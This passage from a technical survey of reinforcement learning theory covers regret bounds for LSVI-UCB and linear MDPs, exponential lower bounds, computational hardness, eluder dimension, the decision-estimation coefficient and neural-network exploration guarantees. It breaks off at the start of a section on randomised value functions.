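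### The proof

Let $\bar w_h$ be the weights of the true backup of $\hat V_{h+1}$, which exist because the MDP is linear. The regression labels equal $\langle\phi_\tau,\bar w_h\rangle$ plus noise from the random next state. The proof first has to show that, with high probability,

$$\bigl|\langle\phi(s,a),\hat w_h-\bar w_h\rangle\bigr|\le\beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^{\top}\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)}$$

for all states and actions. If $\hat V_{h+1}$ were fixed in advance, standard results would allow a $\beta$ of order $\sqrt d\,H$. But the algorithm computes $\hat V_{h+1}$ from the same episodes, so the noise is not independent of it. Jin and colleagues therefore prove the bound for every function that the algorithm could produce. Such a function depends on $d$ weights and a $d\times d$ matrix, or about $d^2$ numbers, and covering them all raises $\beta$ to order $dH$.

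Optimism follows by induction, starting from the end of the episode. If $\hat V_{h+1}$ is at least the optimal value everywhere, its true backup is at least the optimal action value at step $h$. The bonus is at least as large as the regression error, so $\hat Q_h$ is also at least the optimal action value. As in the tabular proof, the regret in each episode is then at most the amount by which the agent overestimates the value of its own policy.

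That overestimate satisfies a recursion. Let $\delta_h$ be the overestimate at the state the agent visits at step $h$, and $\phi_h$ the features of the action it takes there. Then

$$\delta_h\le\delta_{h+1}+\zeta_{h+1}+2\beta\sqrt{\phi_h^{\top}\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi_h}\,,$$

where $\zeta_{h+1}$ is the difference between the expected and the actual overestimate at the next state. These differences are zero on average and add up to only about $H\sqrt T$ over $T=KH$ steps. What remains is the sum of all the bonuses along the agent's path.

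The elliptical potential argument bounds this sum. Adding an observation $\phi$ multiplies the determinant of $\Lambda_h$ by $1+\phi^{\top}\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi$, so an unfamiliar direction makes it grow a lot and a familiar one hardly at all. The determinant starts at 1 and cannot exceed $(1+K)^d$ after $K$ episodes, because no feature vector is longer than 1. With ten features and a million episodes, for instance, the agent can meet an effective count of two or less at most about 340 times at any given step. In general,

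$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\phi_k^{\top}\Lambda_k^{-1}\phi_k\le 2d\log(1+K),$$

and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the square roots add up to at most $\sqrt{2dK\log(1+K)}$. Multiplying by the $H$ steps and by $\beta$, which is of order $dH$, gives a regret of order

$$\sqrt{d^3H^4K}=\sqrt{d^3H^3T}$$

up to logarithms. Neither the number of states nor the number of actions appears.

For ten features and 20 steps, and ignoring constants, the average shortfall drops to one point out of twenty after about 160 million episodes. The tabular example with 1,000 states needed only four million, but the linear example would still need 160 million with $10^{30}$ states. The algorithm re-evaluates its stored transitions in every episode, so its running time grows with the square of the number of episodes. With ten actions, the linear example would take about $5\times10^{20}$ operations.

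### Sharper rates

LSVI-UCB++ (He et al., 2023) improved the regret to order $d\sqrt{H^3K}$. *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Zhang, Zheng and Xue, 2026) describes this as the best possible rate for linear MDPs up to logarithms. The algorithm estimates how much the next state's value varies and gives noisy transitions less weight in the regression. Its bonus coefficient is of order $\sqrt d$. In the example, the number of episodes drops from 160 million to about 800,000.

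"Best possible" refers to the hardest linear MDP with $d$ features. Treating the table of 1,000 states and 10 actions as a linear MDP gives $d=10{,}000$, and the same formula then gives about $8\times10^{11}$ episodes instead of four million, so the features help only if there are few of them.

Regret can grow much more slowly if the best action in every state beats the others by at least some gap $\Delta$. Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected regret of LSVI-UCB++ is then at most of order

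$$\frac{d^2H^3}{\Delta}+d^6H^5,$$

up to logarithms, compared with $d^3H^5/\Delta$ for LSVI-UCB. With ten features, 20 steps and a gap of 0.1, the leading term is 8 million and the older bound 32 billion, but the extra term $d^6H^5$ is 3.2 trillion. For ten features the new bound is therefore the smaller one only when the gap is below about 0.001. They also show that every algorithm must suffer regret of order $dH^3\log K/\Delta$ in some linear MDP. Algorithms that keep an elliptical bonus active throughout learning can incur $d^2H^3/\Delta$, which matches the leading term. Whether a different kind of exploration can save the remaining factor of $d$ is unsettled.

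*A Computationally Efficient and Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear MDPs* (2026) studies the setting where an adversary chooses the losses of every episode in advance and the agent observes only each episode's total loss. Regret still grows like $\sqrt K$, though with a factor of $d^5H^{9/2}$. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) obtains the rate $d\sqrt{H^3K}$ for linear mixture MDPs, in which the transitions combine known models with unknown weights. Its algorithm uses no bonuses and instead acts optimally for one model drawn at random from the agent's current beliefs.

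### When the MDP is only nearly linear

Linear transitions are a strong assumption. In *Minimax Optimal Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Multinomial Logistic MDPs*, Boudart, Gaillard and Rudi (2026) call it fundamentally restrictive and instead use a softmax over next states, which always produces valid probabilities.

Jin and colleagues also analysed LSVI-UCB when the linear model is slightly wrong. Suppose the rewards are within $\zeta$ of a linear function, and the transition probabilities are within $\zeta$ of a linear model in total variation, a distance that adds up the errors over all next states. With a larger bonus, whose size depends on $\zeta$, the regret is at most of order

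$$\sqrt{d^3H^3T}+\zeta dHT .$$

The second term again adds $\zeta dH^2$ per episode to the bound, however many episodes the agent plays. With ten features and 20 steps, an error of 0.001 allows an average shortfall of four points out of twenty, and an error of 0.005 allows a shortfall of all twenty.

### Hiding a reward among nearly orthogonal vectors

*Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) shows that learning can fail badly if we drop the condition on transitions and require only features that predict values well, such as the last layer of a pre-trained network.

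Their example is a binary tree with $H$ levels, in which one of the $2^{H-1}$ leaves gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. The agent knows the whole tree but not which leaf has the reward. Without features, it can only try the leaves one by one. The construction adds features that look informative but do not help.

In $d$ dimensions, at most $d$ vectors can be at right angles to each other, but if their inner products can be as large as $\delta$, the number that fit grows exponentially with $d\delta^2$. Du and colleagues give every state in the tree its own vector from such a set. At each level, only one state leads to the reward. Using that state's vector as the weights predicts a value of about 1 there and at most $\delta$ in absolute value everywhere else. So a linear function approximates the optimal values to within $\delta$, and the same construction works for the values of every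 other policy.

The agent cannot find these weights without knowing where the reward is. Every losing leaf returns 0, and since the vectors barely overlap, this says almost nothing about the others. To find a policy within ½ of optimal with probability 0.9, any algorithm needs at least on the order of

$$\min\bigl\{|\mathcal S|,\;2^H,\;e^{d\delta^2/16}\bigr\}$$

episodes, where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states. The last quantity becomes exponential in $H$ once $\delta$ is around $\sqrt{H/d}$. For a tree with 50 levels and an error of 0.1, about 55,500 features are enough to make the bound $10^{15}$. With 1,000 features and the same error, the last quantity is below 2 and the bound is empty, because so many nearly orthogonal vectors do not fit.

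Random unit vectors work in this construction, so almost any choice of features gives a hard instance. Linear functions are a special case of neural networks, so the bound also applies to networks with such features. Supervised learning could fit the values with polynomially many samples from a fixed data distribution, but the agent doesn't know which distribution to collect data from.

This is compatible with LSVI-UCB's tolerance for errors because the two results measure errors differently. Each of the tree's transition probabilities is also within $\delta$ of a linear model's, but there are up to $2^{H-1}$ next states, and the total variation distance sums the errors over all of them.

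Representing the policy instead of the values does not help either. In the tree, a single feature, +1 for left and −1 for right, represents the optimal policy exactly if the weight at each level has the right sign. The agent still has to guess all the signs correctly before it sees a reward. Du and colleagues prove that learning can take exponentially many episodes even if the optimal policy is exactly linear and has a clear margin. With access to an expert, the agent would need only polynomially many demonstrations.

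### Exactly linear optimal values

These results left open whether the approximation error was the cause. If the optimal action values $Q^*$ are exactly linear, they depend on only $d$ unknown weights per step, and $d$ well-chosen observations should determine them. But to observe $Q^*(s,a)$, the agent must play $a$ and then play optimally, which it cannot yet do.

Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020) proved in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* that an agent may need $\min(e^{\Omega(d)},\Omega(2^H))$ queries, where $\Omega$ hides constant factors, even with a simulator that can start from any state. In their construction, the nearly orthogonal vectors belong to exponentially many actions, and one hidden action is the best in almost every state. Playing it gives its full value immediately, and the rest of the episode gives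 no reward. Any other action leads deeper into a tree, with no reward until the last step.

Exact linearity requires the values to shrink by a constant factor at every level. If the factor is 4.5, a difference of 0.25 between actions at the start shrinks to about $2\times10^{-14}$ after 20 steps. An agent that doesn't find the hidden action by chance has to detect a difference of that size in random final rewards. The difficulty depends on this randomness, because when rewards and transitions are both deterministic, an older algorithm by Wen and Van Roy makes at most $d$ mistakes, however many episodes it plays.

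This construction relies on tiny differences between the best action and the rest. Requiring a constant gap between them rules this out, and with a simulator, that is enough for learning with polynomially many samples. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) shows that it is not enough for an agent that has to play each episode from the start.

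Their MDP has about $e^{d/288}$ actions, or $10^{15}$ for 10,000 features, and one state for each action. Playing an action moves the agent to that action's state with a probability between 1/6 and 1/2, and otherwise to a dead end. One hidden action is optimal in every state, with a gap of at least 1/24. The agent can identify this action only by choosing it or by reaching the last step. In a 20-step episode, it reaches the last step at most about once in 500,000 attempts. A simulator removes the difficulty by placing the agent directly in the last step, where about $d$ rewards determine the hidden weights.

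Wang and colleagues also give conditions under which the online agent can learn efficiently. One condition is that any policy's mean squared shortfall is at most a constant times the square of its mean shortfall. This rules out policies like those in the hard example, which can be nearly perfect in most states and terrible in a few rare ones.

Both constructions use exponentially many actions, which turned out to be unavoidable. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2022) describes later results by Weisz and others showing that polynomially many samples suffice when $Q^*$ is exactly linear and the number of actions is constant. The problem becomes hard as the number of actions grows past the number of features. Du and colleagues' tree has only two actions, so its hardness does come from the approximation error.

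### Enough data, too much computation

When $Q^*$ and the optimal state values $V^*$ are both linear, polynomially many samples are enough to learn a near-optimal policy, for any number of actions. Kane and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do this in polynomial time unless NP = RP. Few complexity theorists expect NP = RP, which would mean that randomised algorithms could quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

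The proof turns a logic puzzle into an MDP. The puzzle has true-or-false variables, clauses such as "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or $x_3$", and at most one solution. Each state is an assignment of the variables. The environment presents a clause that the assignment violates, and the three actions each flip one of its variables. At least one of these flips must match the solution. If all variables are false and the solution is (true, true, false, true), then flipping $x_1$ or $x_2$ reduces the number of wrong variables from three to two, while flipping $x_3$ increases it to four. The agent gets a large reward for reaching the solution, so finding a good policy solves the puzzle.

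The number of wrong variables is a linear function of the assignment, so one can choose polynomially many features in which the optimal values are linear. Replacing each three-way choice of action with two binary choices extends the result to MDPs with only two actions. All transitions are deterministic. The 2022 paper ruled out polynomial time but left open whether the time required is exponential. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023) showed in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that it is exponential in the number of features and in the horizon, assuming that randomised algorithms need exponential time for such puzzles.

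### Which assumption makes the difference

LSVI-UCB works because the Bellman backup of every value function it might produce is linear in the features, even if the function is wrong or includes a bonus. The algorithm can therefore estimate each backup by linear regression on observed next states, one step at a time, and errors add across steps rather than multiply. Linearity of $Q^*$ alone is not enough, because the agent has only wrong estimates while it learns, and their backups may not be linear.

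| What is linear in the features | Samples needed | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Transitions and rewards | polynomial | polynomial |
| Backups of linear functions (Bellman completeness) | polynomial | polynomial algorithms for deterministic transitions or a constant number of actions |
| Action values of every policy | polynomial | polynomial algorithms with a simulator or for deterministic transitions |
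| $Q^*$ and $V^*$ | polynomial | not polynomial unless NP = RP |
| $Q^*$ only, exponentially many actions | exponential | |
| Action values of every policy, with errors near $\sqrt{H/d}$ | exponential, even with two actions | |

Bellman completeness is not quite enough for LSVI-UCB, because it covers only the backups of linear functions, and LSVI-UCB adds a bonus that is the square root of a quadratic function of the features. Algorithms with polynomial sample requirements instead consider all value functions consistent with the data and act on the most optimistic one, which requires solving a hard non-convex problem in every round.

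Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo (2026), in *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions*, avoid bonuses. Their algorithm builds, step by step, a small set of policies whose feature vectors span every feature vector that any policy can reach, then learns the rewards from these policies' data. It runs in polynomial time when the action set is finite and transitions are deterministic, though rewards and starting states may be random. As of July 2026, they described the case of random transitions as open.

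Completeness is also awkward for large networks because adding a feature can break it. The larger class contains new functions whose backups must also be linear. If we instead assume that the action values of every policy are linear, adding features preserves the assumption. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (Ke, Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm under this assumption, again for deterministic transitions, with regret of order $\sqrt{d^2H^6K}$.

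A return collected under an old policy no longer measures the current one, and an agent without a simulator cannot go back to the same state to collect another. Their algorithm therefore freezes the policy in well-explored states. In each episode, the basic version finds the last step at which the chosen action was still poorly explored and stores only the return from that step on. The policy is already frozen in every later state the episode visits, so the stored return remains valid.

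*Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability* (2025) proves that finding a near-optimal policy is NP-hard if the action values are linear only for a restricted set of greedy policies, rather than for every policy.

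## Neural networks in exploration theory: eluder dimension and wide networks

The regret proof for LSVI-UCB works because an agent can meet an unfamiliar direction in a $d$-dimensional feature space only a limited number of times. A neural network has no fixed feature space, so a similar proof needs another way to count unfamiliar situations. In 2013, Russo and Van Roy proposed the eluder dimension, which applies to any class of functions. It is small for linear functions but very large for a single ReLU unit, so most positive results about networks either restrict the class of networks or keep the network close to a linear model.

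### Counting surprises

Suppose a learner observes an unknown function $f^*$ from a known class $\mathcal F$ at one input after another. An input is a surprise if some function in the class agrees with $f^*$ on all earlier inputs, up to a tolerance $\varepsilon$, but differs from it by more than $\varepsilon$ on the new one. The eluder dimension is the largest number of surprises that one sequence can contain. For a sequence $x_1,\dots,x_m$ of surprises, Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, require for every $i$ a function $f_i\in\mathcal F$ with

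$$|f_i(x_i)-f^*(x_i)|>\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_{j<i}\bigl(f_i(x_j)-f^*(x_j)\bigr)^2\le\varepsilon^2 .$$

For the functions $f(x)=\theta x$, with $\theta$ and $x$ between −1 and 1 and $f^*=0$, the two conditions together require $x_i^2$ to be larger than the sum of all earlier squares, so the sum more than doubles with every surprise. The sum starts above $\varepsilon^2$, and no single square exceeds 1. For $\varepsilon=0.001$, there can therefore be at most about 20 surprises, even though the class has only one parameter. With $d$ parameters and weights of length at most $R$, the eluder dimension is of order $d\log(R/\varepsilon)$, and Li and colleagues show that this is tight.

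Some classes that are far from linear also have a small eluder dimension. A parity function takes $d$ inputs, each +1 or −1, and multiplies a hidden subset of them. Every surprising input adds an independent equation about the subset, so the eluder dimension is at most $d$. Representing parity functions as a monotone function of a linear model takes at least $2^{d/2}-1$ features, or over a million when $d = 40$.

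### From surprises to regret

The simplest setting is a bandit, a one-step task in which the agent chooses an action $x$ and observes a noisy reward with mean $f^*(x)$. After each round the agent finds the function $\hat f_t$ that fits its data best, and keeps every function close to it on past inputs:

$$\mathcal F_t=\Bigl\{f\in\mathcal F:\sum_{i<t}\bigl(f(x_i)-\hat f_t(x_i)\bigr)^2\le\beta\Bigr\}.$$

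It then picks the action for which some function in $\mathcal F_t$ predicts the highest reward. If $\beta$ is large enough, $f^*$ stays in the set with high probability. When it does, the regret in that round is at most the width of the set at the chosen action, which is the largest difference between two members' predictions for that action. For linear functions, this width equals the LSVI-UCB bonus up to a constant.

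Write $d_E$ for the eluder dimension at tolerance $\varepsilon$. Osband and Van Roy (2014), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension*, use the fact that the width can exceed $\varepsilon$ in at most

$$\Bigl(\frac{4\beta}{\varepsilon^2}+1\Bigr)d_E$$

rounds of a bandit. The $n$-th largest width is therefore at most about $2\sqrt{\beta d_E/n}$, and over $T$ rounds the widths add up to at most about $4\sqrt{\beta d_E T}$. Widths below $1/T$ contribute at most 1 in total, so it is enough to set $\varepsilon=1/T$.

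The number $\beta$ grows with the logarithm of the number of functions the agent has to tell apart, and this logarithm is roughly the number of parameters. For linear functions, both $\beta$ and $d_E$ are of order $d$, and the regret is of order $d\sqrt T$, the best possible rate for linear bandits. Osband and Van Roy prove a bound of this form for agents that learn a model of an MDP's rewards and transitions, with an additional factor for how much errors in the predicted next state change future values.

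The same approach shows why sharing a representation between tasks helps. *Provable General Function Class Representation Learning in Multitask Bandits and MDPs* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) considers $M$ tasks whose rewards are linear in $k$ shared features, which the agent has to learn. If $L$ is the logarithm of the number of possible feature maps, the total regret is of order $\sqrt{MTd_E(Mk+L)}$. With 100 tasks, ten features and $L=1000$, this is about a seventh of the bound for learning each task separately.

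### GOLF

In a task with several steps, the agent must judge a candidate function by whether its values at one step are consistent with its values at the next. GOLF (global optimism based on local fitting), which Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi introduced in 2021, does this for a general function class. A candidate is a list of functions $f_1,\dots,f_H$, one per step. For each step $h$, GOLF labels every past transition with the reward plus $\max_{a'}f_{h+1}(s',a')$, and keeps the candidate only if $f_h$ fits these labels almost as well as the best function in the class.

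Subtracting the error of the best fit removes the noise from random transitions. If an action leads to a state worth 0 or 1 with equal probability, its true value is 0.5, and even the true value function has a mean squared error of 0.25. The best fit to the labels has about the same error, so the difference is close to zero. This argument needs Bellman completeness, because otherwise the function class may not contain the function that the labels average out to.

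GOLF chooses the surviving candidate with the highest value at the starting state and acts greedily on it for one episode. The true value function survives with high probability, so the choice is optimistic, meaning that its value at the starting state is at least the optimal value. The regret of the episode is then at most the expected sum of the candidate's Bellman errors (the gaps between its values and their backups) along the agent's path.

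The Bellman eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of policies in which each policy can have a large average Bellman error even though the average errors were small under the earlier policies. If this dimension is $d$, the function class has $N$ members, and the rewards in each episode sum to at most 1, then GOLF's regret over $K$ episodes is of order $H\sqrt{dK\log N}$, up to logarithmic factors.

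No one knows how to run GOLF with a neural network. It requires finding the most optimistic of all weight settings that pass the test at every step, and neither the objective nor the constraints are convex. Ordinary training finds only one function that fits the data. Osband and Van Roy call the optimistic version of their algorithm computationally intractable even for an agent that can plan in a known MDP.

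### A single ReLU unit

Even with unlimited computation, the bounds say little about networks. Let the actions be the unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, and let the reward be

$$f^*(a)=\max(\langle\theta,a\rangle-0.9,\;0)$$

for an unknown unit vector $\theta$. The reward is zero except in a small cap around $\theta$, where it rises to 0.1. In 20 dimensions the cap covers about one action in 70 million. An action outside it returns zero and rules out only the values of $\theta$ close to that action.

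Li and colleagues use this family to bound the eluder dimension from below. They choose many unit vectors so far apart that no cap around one contains another. Zero rewards at the earlier vectors are compatible with a positive reward at the next one, so each vector counts toward the eluder dimension. In 20 dimensions, there are at least $5^{10}$ such vectors, almost ten million, with $\varepsilon=0.1$, and at least $50^{10}$, about $10^{17}$, with $\varepsilon=0.01$.

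Dong, Yang and Ma (2021) prove a stronger lower bound for the same class, of order $(1/\varepsilon)^{d-1}$, in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*. Zhang (2022) points out in *Conservative Dual Policy Optimization for Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that setting $\varepsilon=1/T$ makes the eluder dimension at least of order $T^{d-1}$, so the regret bound $\sqrt{d_ET}$ is at least of order $T^{d/2}$. For $d=3$ and $T=10^6$, this is $10^9$, ignoring constants, although regret cannot exceed $10^6$ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The smaller exponent of Li and colleagues, $d/2$, still gives a regret bound of order $T^{5/4}$ in three dimensions.

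The choice $\varepsilon=1/T$ makes the bound looser than necessary. If the eluder dimension is at most of order $(1/\varepsilon)^{d-1}$, counting only widths above $T^{-1/(d+1)}$ gives a regret of order $T^{d/(d+1)}$, which is sublinear. But reducing the average shortfall to 0.1 would take about $10^{d+1}$ rounds, or $10^{21}$ in 20 dimensions.

A better proof could not remove this difficulty, because Dong and colleagues show that every algorithm needs at least order $(1/\varepsilon)^{d-2}$ samples to find a near-optimal action for a single ReLU unit. Optimism can also make an easy problem hard. In their example, the true reward is linear, so $d$ noiseless observations would determine it if the agent knew this, but the agent considers all two-layer networks of width $d$. An optimistic agent needs exponentially many rounds, because its data never rule out a linear function with an extra spike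 somewhere it has not tried.

The large eluder dimension comes from the flat part of the ReLU. If the activation's slope is always between $\mu>0$ and $L$, the eluder dimension of a single unit is at most of order $d\,(L/\mu)^2$, up to a logarithm. A leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.1 for negative inputs satisfies this condition, with $(L/\mu)^2=100$. But the problem returns in a two-layer network with just two such units, because they can be combined into an ordinary ReLU. If $\ell$ is the leaky ReLU, then $\ell(z)+0.1\,\ell(-z)$ is $0.99z$ for positive $z$ and zero for negative $z$.

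Lu and colleagues' theorem assumes that the eluder dimension grows at most logarithmically as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Classes of ReLU networks on continuous inputs do not meet this condition, so the theorem does not explain their experiments with a neural representation.

### The decision-estimation coefficient

The eluder dimension depends only on the function class. It ignores what an agent can observe besides the reward, and it can be much larger than the true difficulty of a problem. Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, define a measure that bounds regret from below as well as from above. Let $M$ be a model of the environment, $f^M(\pi)$ the expected reward of a decision $\pi$ under that model, and $\pi_M$ the best decision. In reinforcement learning, a decision is a whole policy. For a class $\mathcal M$ of models and a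 current guess $\bar M$, the decision-estimation coefficient is

$$\mathrm{dec}_\gamma(\mathcal M,\bar M)=\min_{p}\max_{M\in\mathcal M}\;\mathbb E_{\pi\sim p}\Bigl[f^M(\pi_M)-f^M(\pi)-\gamma\,D^2\bigl(M(\pi),\bar M(\pi)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The learner chooses a probability distribution $p$ over decisions, and an adversary then chooses the true model. The first part of the bracket is the learner's regret. The second is $\gamma$ times the squared Hellinger distance between what the learner would observe under the true model and under its guess. This distance measures how much the observation reveals. A small coefficient means the learner can always find a distribution with which it either earns nearly the best reward or learns that its guess is wrong.

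Let $\mathrm{dec}_\gamma$ be the value for the worst guess. Foster and colleagues prove, up to constants and logarithms, that

$$\max_\gamma\min\{\mathrm{dec}_\gamma T,\;\gamma\}\;\lesssim\;\text{Regret}(T)\;\lesssim\;\min_\gamma\max\{\mathrm{dec}_\gamma T,\;\gamma\,\mathrm{est}(\mathcal M)\},$$

where both sides use a version of the coefficient restricted to models near the guess. The lower bound holds for the hardest model in the class, whatever the algorithm. The number $\mathrm{est}(\mathcal M)$ measures how hard the class is to estimate, and is $\log|\mathcal M|$ for a finite one. For a bandit with $A$ unrelated actions, the coefficient is about $A/\gamma$. The two terms on the left are equal at $\gamma=\sqrt{AT}$, which gives the correct rate of $\sqrt{AT}$.

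For the ReLU reward in 20 dimensions, suppose the learner guesses that the reward is zero everywhere. Whatever distribution it chooses, there is a $\theta$ whose cap it hits at most once in 70 million tries. If that is the true $\theta$, the learner loses about 0.1 per round and almost never sees evidence against its guess. The coefficient therefore stays above 0.05 until $\gamma$ reaches nearly two million, and the lower bound allows regret to grow linearly for tens of millions of rounds. For ReLU bandits in $d$ dimensions, Foster and colleagues obtain a tight lower bound of order $2^d$.

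They also show that the coefficient is small whenever the eluder dimension or the Bellman eluder dimension is small. Their upper bounds are mainly useful for agents that learn a model of the environment, because a class of value functions is compatible with a huge set of models. The algorithm must also solve the min-max problem in every round, which is practical only for classes with a convenient structure.

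### Networks that behave like kernels

One way to get a guarantee is to make the network so wide that it becomes a linear model. Let $\theta_0$ be a network's random initial weights. Near them,

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\bigl\langle\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0),\,\theta-\theta_0\bigr\rangle .$$

The right-hand side is linear in the weights, with one fixed feature per weight. With suitable scaling, a wider network can fit the same data with a smaller change in each weight, so the approximation becomes more accurate. This is the neural tangent kernel regime. A kernel is a function that returns the inner product of two inputs' feature vectors, and a regression can use these inner products without computing the features themselves.

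Neural optimistic value iteration, which Yang, Jin and co-authors proposed in 2020, runs LSVI-UCB in this regime. The agent fits a wide network to backed-up values at each step and adds the elliptical bonus computed from the gradient features. Because the number of features far exceeds the amount of data, the analysis instead measures difficulty by the logarithm of the determinant in the elliptical potential argument, which serves as a kind of effective dimension. The regret is of order $\sqrt K$ times a factor that depends on the effective dimension and the horizon. The bound is useful only if the data concentrate in relatively few directions of the feature space, since a bound proportional to the effective dimension is trivial when that dimension grows faster than $\sqrt K$.

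*Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) gives the clearest result on how wide the network has to be. It studies tasks in which the agent only partially observes the state. The agent treats its last $\ell$ actions and observations as the state. It trains a ReLU network to estimate action values under the current policy, then applies the Hedge update at every such state, as POLITEX does. Over $N$ steps, it updates the policy $N^{1/3}$ times and trains the network for $N^{2/3}$ steps between updates. For a million steps, that means 100 updates with 10,000 training steps each.

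The regret is of order $N^{5/6}$, an average of 0.1 per step after a million steps, before constants. This rate requires a wide network for two reasons. Replacing a network of width $m$ by its linear approximation adds about $m^{-1/12}$ to the regret per step, and keeping this below $N^{-1/6}$ requires $m\ge N^2$. A network with $p$ inputs also approximates the true values only to within about $m^{-2/p}$, which requires $m\ge N^{p/12}$. With up to 24 inputs, the first condition is stricter, and a million steps require a width of $10^{12}$, which gives each layer $10^{24}$ weights. With 100 inputs, the second condition is stricter and requires a width of $10^{50}$.

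The theorem also assumes that the influence of events older than the last $\ell$ steps decays geometrically, that a good network exists close to the random initial weights, and that the data cover the states the optimal policy visits (a concentrability condition). The last assumption removes much of the exploration problem. The experiment used a small maze with 11 states and seven observations, and a network with two hidden layers of width 64, trained for 100,000 steps. The theorem requires a width of $10^{10}$ for that many steps. The method was more stable than Q-learning and converged earlier than an actor-critic baseline, but the theorem can't explain these results because the network was far too narrow for it to apply.

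### Why such networks do not learn features

The random initial weights fix the network's features, and training in the kernel regime changes only how the network combines them. If the true value depends on one direction in a 100-dimensional input, training can turn an ordinary network's hidden units towards that direction, but a kernel-like network has to approximate the function with features spread over all directions.

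Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Going Beyond Linear RL*, note that approximating even a two-layer network in this way can take $d^{\mathrm{poly}(1/\epsilon)}$ samples, where $\epsilon$ is the accuracy. For example, a polynomial of degree four in 100 inputs has about $10^8$ coefficients if we treat every product of inputs as a feature, but only about 500 parameters if it is a sum of five terms, each a power of one linear combination of the inputs. When transitions are deterministic and the class of such sums contains the optimal values, their algorithm finds an optimal policy with on the order of 500 samples, even without a simulator.

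For two-layer ReLU networks, the algorithm needs a simulator that can start from any state and action. It works backwards from the last step, samples random inputs, and recovers the network's weights, first roughly from averages of the data and then accurately by gradient descent. The number of samples is polynomial in the input dimension and the width if the weights are well-conditioned, meaning that no hidden unit's weight vector is nearly a linear combination of the others. The bound also requires either a completeness condition or a gap in value between the best action and the rest.

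The hard ReLU example does not contradict this result because these networks have no bias term. A unit without a bias responds to half of all directions, so random inputs always provide information about it. The example needs the threshold of 0.9 to hide the reward. A constant input could imitate a bias, but the theorem requires a simulator that can vary every input freely.

### Smoothness, or a lower target

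Another approach is to assume that the value function is smooth. If the only assumption about a reward function of $d$ variables is that its slope is bounded, the best possible regret is of order $T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}$. This is sublinear, but in 20 dimensions it takes about $10^{22}$ rounds to bring the average shortfall down to 0.1. Faster rates need functions with many bounded derivatives.

*Understanding Deep Neural Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning via ε-Greedy Exploration* (Liu, Viano and Cevher, 2022) proves sublinear regret for deep networks under such an assumption. Like DQN, the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value most of the time and a random action with a small probability, without an exploration bonus. If the value function has smoothness $\alpha$ (roughly, the number of bounded derivatives), a width of order $T^{d/(2\alpha+d)}$ is enough for $T$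 episodes, where $d$ is the input dimension. With 20 inputs and $\alpha=10$, a width of about 1,000 is enough for a million episodes, up to logarithmic factors.

This kind of exploration can have sublinear regret and still be very slow to find distant rewards. In the corridor of 30 steps, suppose an agent chooses randomly between the two directions 10% of the time and its network initially prefers the wrong direction everywhere. The agent then reaches the end about once in $10^{39}$ episodes. A bound for a fixed horizon can still be sublinear in $T$ because its constants may grow exponentially with the horizon.

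Dong and colleagues aim for a local maximum, an action that no small change improves, rather than the best action. Their algorithm, ViOlin, fits a model to the observed rewards and to the slope and curvature of the reward near the last action, then takes the action with the highest predicted reward. For two-layer networks, its regret relative to approximate local maxima is of order $T^{3/4}$ and doesn't depend on the number of action dimensions. Rewards must be noiseless, since with noise any algorithm may need a number of samples proportional to the dimension. The guarantee is trivial in the hard ReLU example, because every action in the flat region counts as a local maximum. It becomes a guarantee about the best action only when every local maximum is global, for instance when the network's structure makes the reward concave.

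### Trained networks and the worst case

The eluder dimension depends on every function a network could represent, but training tends to find only certain kinds. Rahaman and co-authors showed in 2019 that ReLU networks trained by gradient descent fit slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. After training on a thousand zero rewards, such a network will usually predict values near zero between the data points too, even though its weights could produce a spike there. This helps prediction, but it gives the agent no reason to visit places where there might be a spike.

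Searching for optimistic functions undoes this tendency because it looks for the unusual weights. Dong and colleagues report that optimism has not proved useful in deep reinforcement learning with learned models, partly because optimising over networks leads to huge imagined returns. Zhang describes the same over-exploration when an agent samples a model at random and acts on it. His algorithm first optimises the policy for the model that best fits the data, then improves the average value over several plausible models without moving far from that first policy. He proves that its expected regret is at most three times the bound for the sampling method, and in his experiments it explored more efficiently. For ReLU networks, the sampling method's bound is larger than the trivial one, so the theorem does not explain the improvement.

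## Randomised value functions: from linear proofs to Atari

Optimistic agents need either a bonus computed from fixed features or a search for the most optimistic function that fits the data, and nobody can run that search with a neural network. An agent can avoid both by drawing one value function at random from those that are plausible given the data, and acting on it for a whole episode. The plausible functions agree where data are plentiful but differ where data are scarce, so a draw will sometimes overestimate the value of a rarely visited state. The agent then goes there and learns its actual value more accurately. The idea comes from Thompson sampling, a 1933 method for choosing between options with unknown success rates.

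### The deep sea

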